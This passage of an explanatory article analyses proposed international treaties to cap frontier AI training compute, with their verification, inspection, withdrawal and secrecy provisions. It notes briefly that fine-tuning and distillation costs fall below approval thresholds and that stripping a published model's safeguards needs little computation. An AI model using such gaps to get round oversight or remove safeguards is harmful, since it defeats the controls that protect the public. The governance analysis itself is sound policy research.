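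Scher and colleagues argue that governments already use force when they feel threatened, and cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think writing down the conditions for doing so might deter cheating and limit abuse. But a state that never joined the treaty has not agreed to accept an attack. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which most lawyers think applies only when an armed attack has begun or is imminent, and a training run does not meet that condition. The threat would also be much less credible against a country with nuclear weapons.

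A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would have a strong reason to refuse. The proposal acknowledges this problem, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters.

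### A global cap and a certificate for countries

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty in 2023 that also sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards for systems above 10^21 FLOP. Unlike the MIRI draft, it bans possessing and using models above the ceiling, as well as developing them. Read literally, it would outlaw GPT-4 and every downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3.2.

The treaty's provisions for enforcing this much wider ban are less detailed. Governments would report large concentrations of chips, but the treaty does not define "large", and it leaves inspections and the agency that would run them to later negotiations. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Members would review the ceiling every year and could leave on six months' notice.

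In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a system for civilian AI only, in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to show that its laws met agreed standards and that its officials enforced those laws. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and would not export AI chips to those countries.

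Aviation has a similar system. American officials check whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. When Mexico fell short in 2021, its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the country regained its rating in 2023. This gave Mexico a strong reason to fix the problem without American inspectors having to examine every Mexican aircraft.

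Certification combines territorial jurisdiction with a territorial trade rule. Each government regulates the developers on its own soil, and other governments judge how well it does so. Certification would probably work best on countries that depend on foreign chips and customers. China would have less to lose because it has a large home market and makes some of its own chips. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban, because they couldn't tell by looking at a shirt whether an uncertified AI model had helped to design it.

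A certificate also cannot replace the search for hidden chips, because a government could pass good laws, inspect its companies honestly and still run its own secret project. The MIRI draft does more to guard against that possibility, which is one reason it is much more intrusive.

### What earlier inspections suggest

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026 it held a two-day online event where more than 20 teams used the data to study AI governance, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. The resulting work is short, and its counts depend on how the teams classified each agreement.

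*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Others only required members to consult one another or report on themselves. States created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but, by this count, none in the 2000s. The count for the 2000s appears to conflict with the Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty of 2006, whose members must accept IAEA inspections.

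Wan and colleagues conclude that states accept strong verification when they trust each other somewhat and both feel vulnerable, as was the case with the INF Treaty. The MIRI draft would place foreign inspectors permanently inside private data centres, which the 40% figure shows is unusual. The figure doesn't show that agreements without inspectors fail, and the landmine ban is a counterexample.

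*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined who carries out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more than two parties, they did so in 53% of cases, while a body created by the treaty carried out inspections in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%.

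The team also found that international bodies tended to get wider access to areas, while states that inspected each other got closer access to particular items. The team gives no figures, but the earlier cases illustrate the difference. An OPCW challenge inspection can cover a whole site, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk examined missile canisters.

An AI agreement would need both kinds of access. Inspectors need item access at declared data centres to check serial numbers and see what particular chips are computing. They also need to enter undeclared buildings to find secret clusters.

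The MIRI draft has stronger provisions for items than for areas. American and Chinese inspectors would work continuously at declared sites, but a challenge inspection elsewhere would need unanimous consent from the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state can block a challenge inspection alone. In Chennery and colleagues' data, international institutions ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications.

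Another version of the MIRI text avoids this veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a council of 15 states approve an inspection by majority vote, which would be a better way to find hidden chips. The two-power version evidently includes a veto on the assumption that Washington and Beijing would insist on one, and it relies on each country's intelligence agencies to make up for some of the lost access.

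### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A limit on computing does not stop researchers from using it more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in four years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The sixteen-chip limit would weaken just as fast, and within three years one H100 could do work that takes more than sixteen today. Finke (2026) agrees in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap alone would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

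The draft treaty would also ban research that would make general AI systems much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient chips. It would still allow research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

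The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. A useful idea needs no building or power supply, and a small team could test it with fewer than sixteen chips. Scher himself called verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would also face the objection that Daniel Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. In 1979, the government dropped the case most likely to settle the question.

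A related objection is that chips may stop being the main obstacle. Developers could get better results by letting a model work longer on each answer, or could find an approach to AI that needs much less hardware. The draft would let its technical body tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but keeping them tighter for longer would require the Executive Council's agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach could make enforcement substantially harder, and argue that this is a reason to act soon. Their reply is reasonable if the change is gradual. But if a single discovery made sixteen chips enough to train a dangerous model, officials might learn of it only after someone had trained one.

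### Models that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft does not try to recall these models. Scher and colleagues say governments cannot feasibly stop people from using published weights but can prevent anyone from greatly improving them, which is the purpose of the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training.

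That limit would cover a large effort to improve an old model, but not the cheaper ways of changing one. Suppose someone spends $10,000 on distillation, roughly what DeepSeek's fine-tuning reportedly cost, and rents H100s at $2 an hour. This buys 5,000 hours of chip time, or about 7 × 10^21 operations, which is too little to require approval. Removing a published model's safeguards can take much less computation. The draft could therefore slow the development of more capable models without preventing people from misusing existing ones.

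The authors considered this acceptable because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warn that if developers train a model that can, an agreement would have to restrict how people run models as well as how they train them. That would be harder to check, since a model might use the same chips to answer ordinary questions and design a better training method within the same minute. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this assumption is now weaker.

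### Inspectors and secrets

A company's training code and data are among its most valuable secrets. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to show both to inspectors from a rival country before a medium-sized training run. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Their protections include supervised access, records of who has seen what, and a ban on taking data or storage devices out of the building. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

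Another clause undermines these protections by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, so that each can check compliance for itself. An American company's code could therefore reach the Chinese government even if nobody suspected a violation. Under the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the agency instead keeps details of a declared training run to itself unless it finds a breach.

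A freeze on training would make some of these secrets less valuable, because a rival that learned a better method could not lawfully use it in a large training run. They would regain that value if the agreement collapsed. Lighter checks on military sites are also risky, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably put the project there. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this conflict between secrecy and inspection.

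### How long the limits would last

Scher and colleagues want the limits to stay until researchers agree on how to make far more capable AI safe and have a record of success over several years. They think this could take decades. Finke reviewed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. He recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for allowing more training.

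He also suggests four months' notice for leaving, compared with a year in the MIRI draft. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members could respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. But a departing member may already have 100,000 chips, enough to reach the cap in seven hours. So the length of the notice matters less than whether the member gives up its chips before it leaves.
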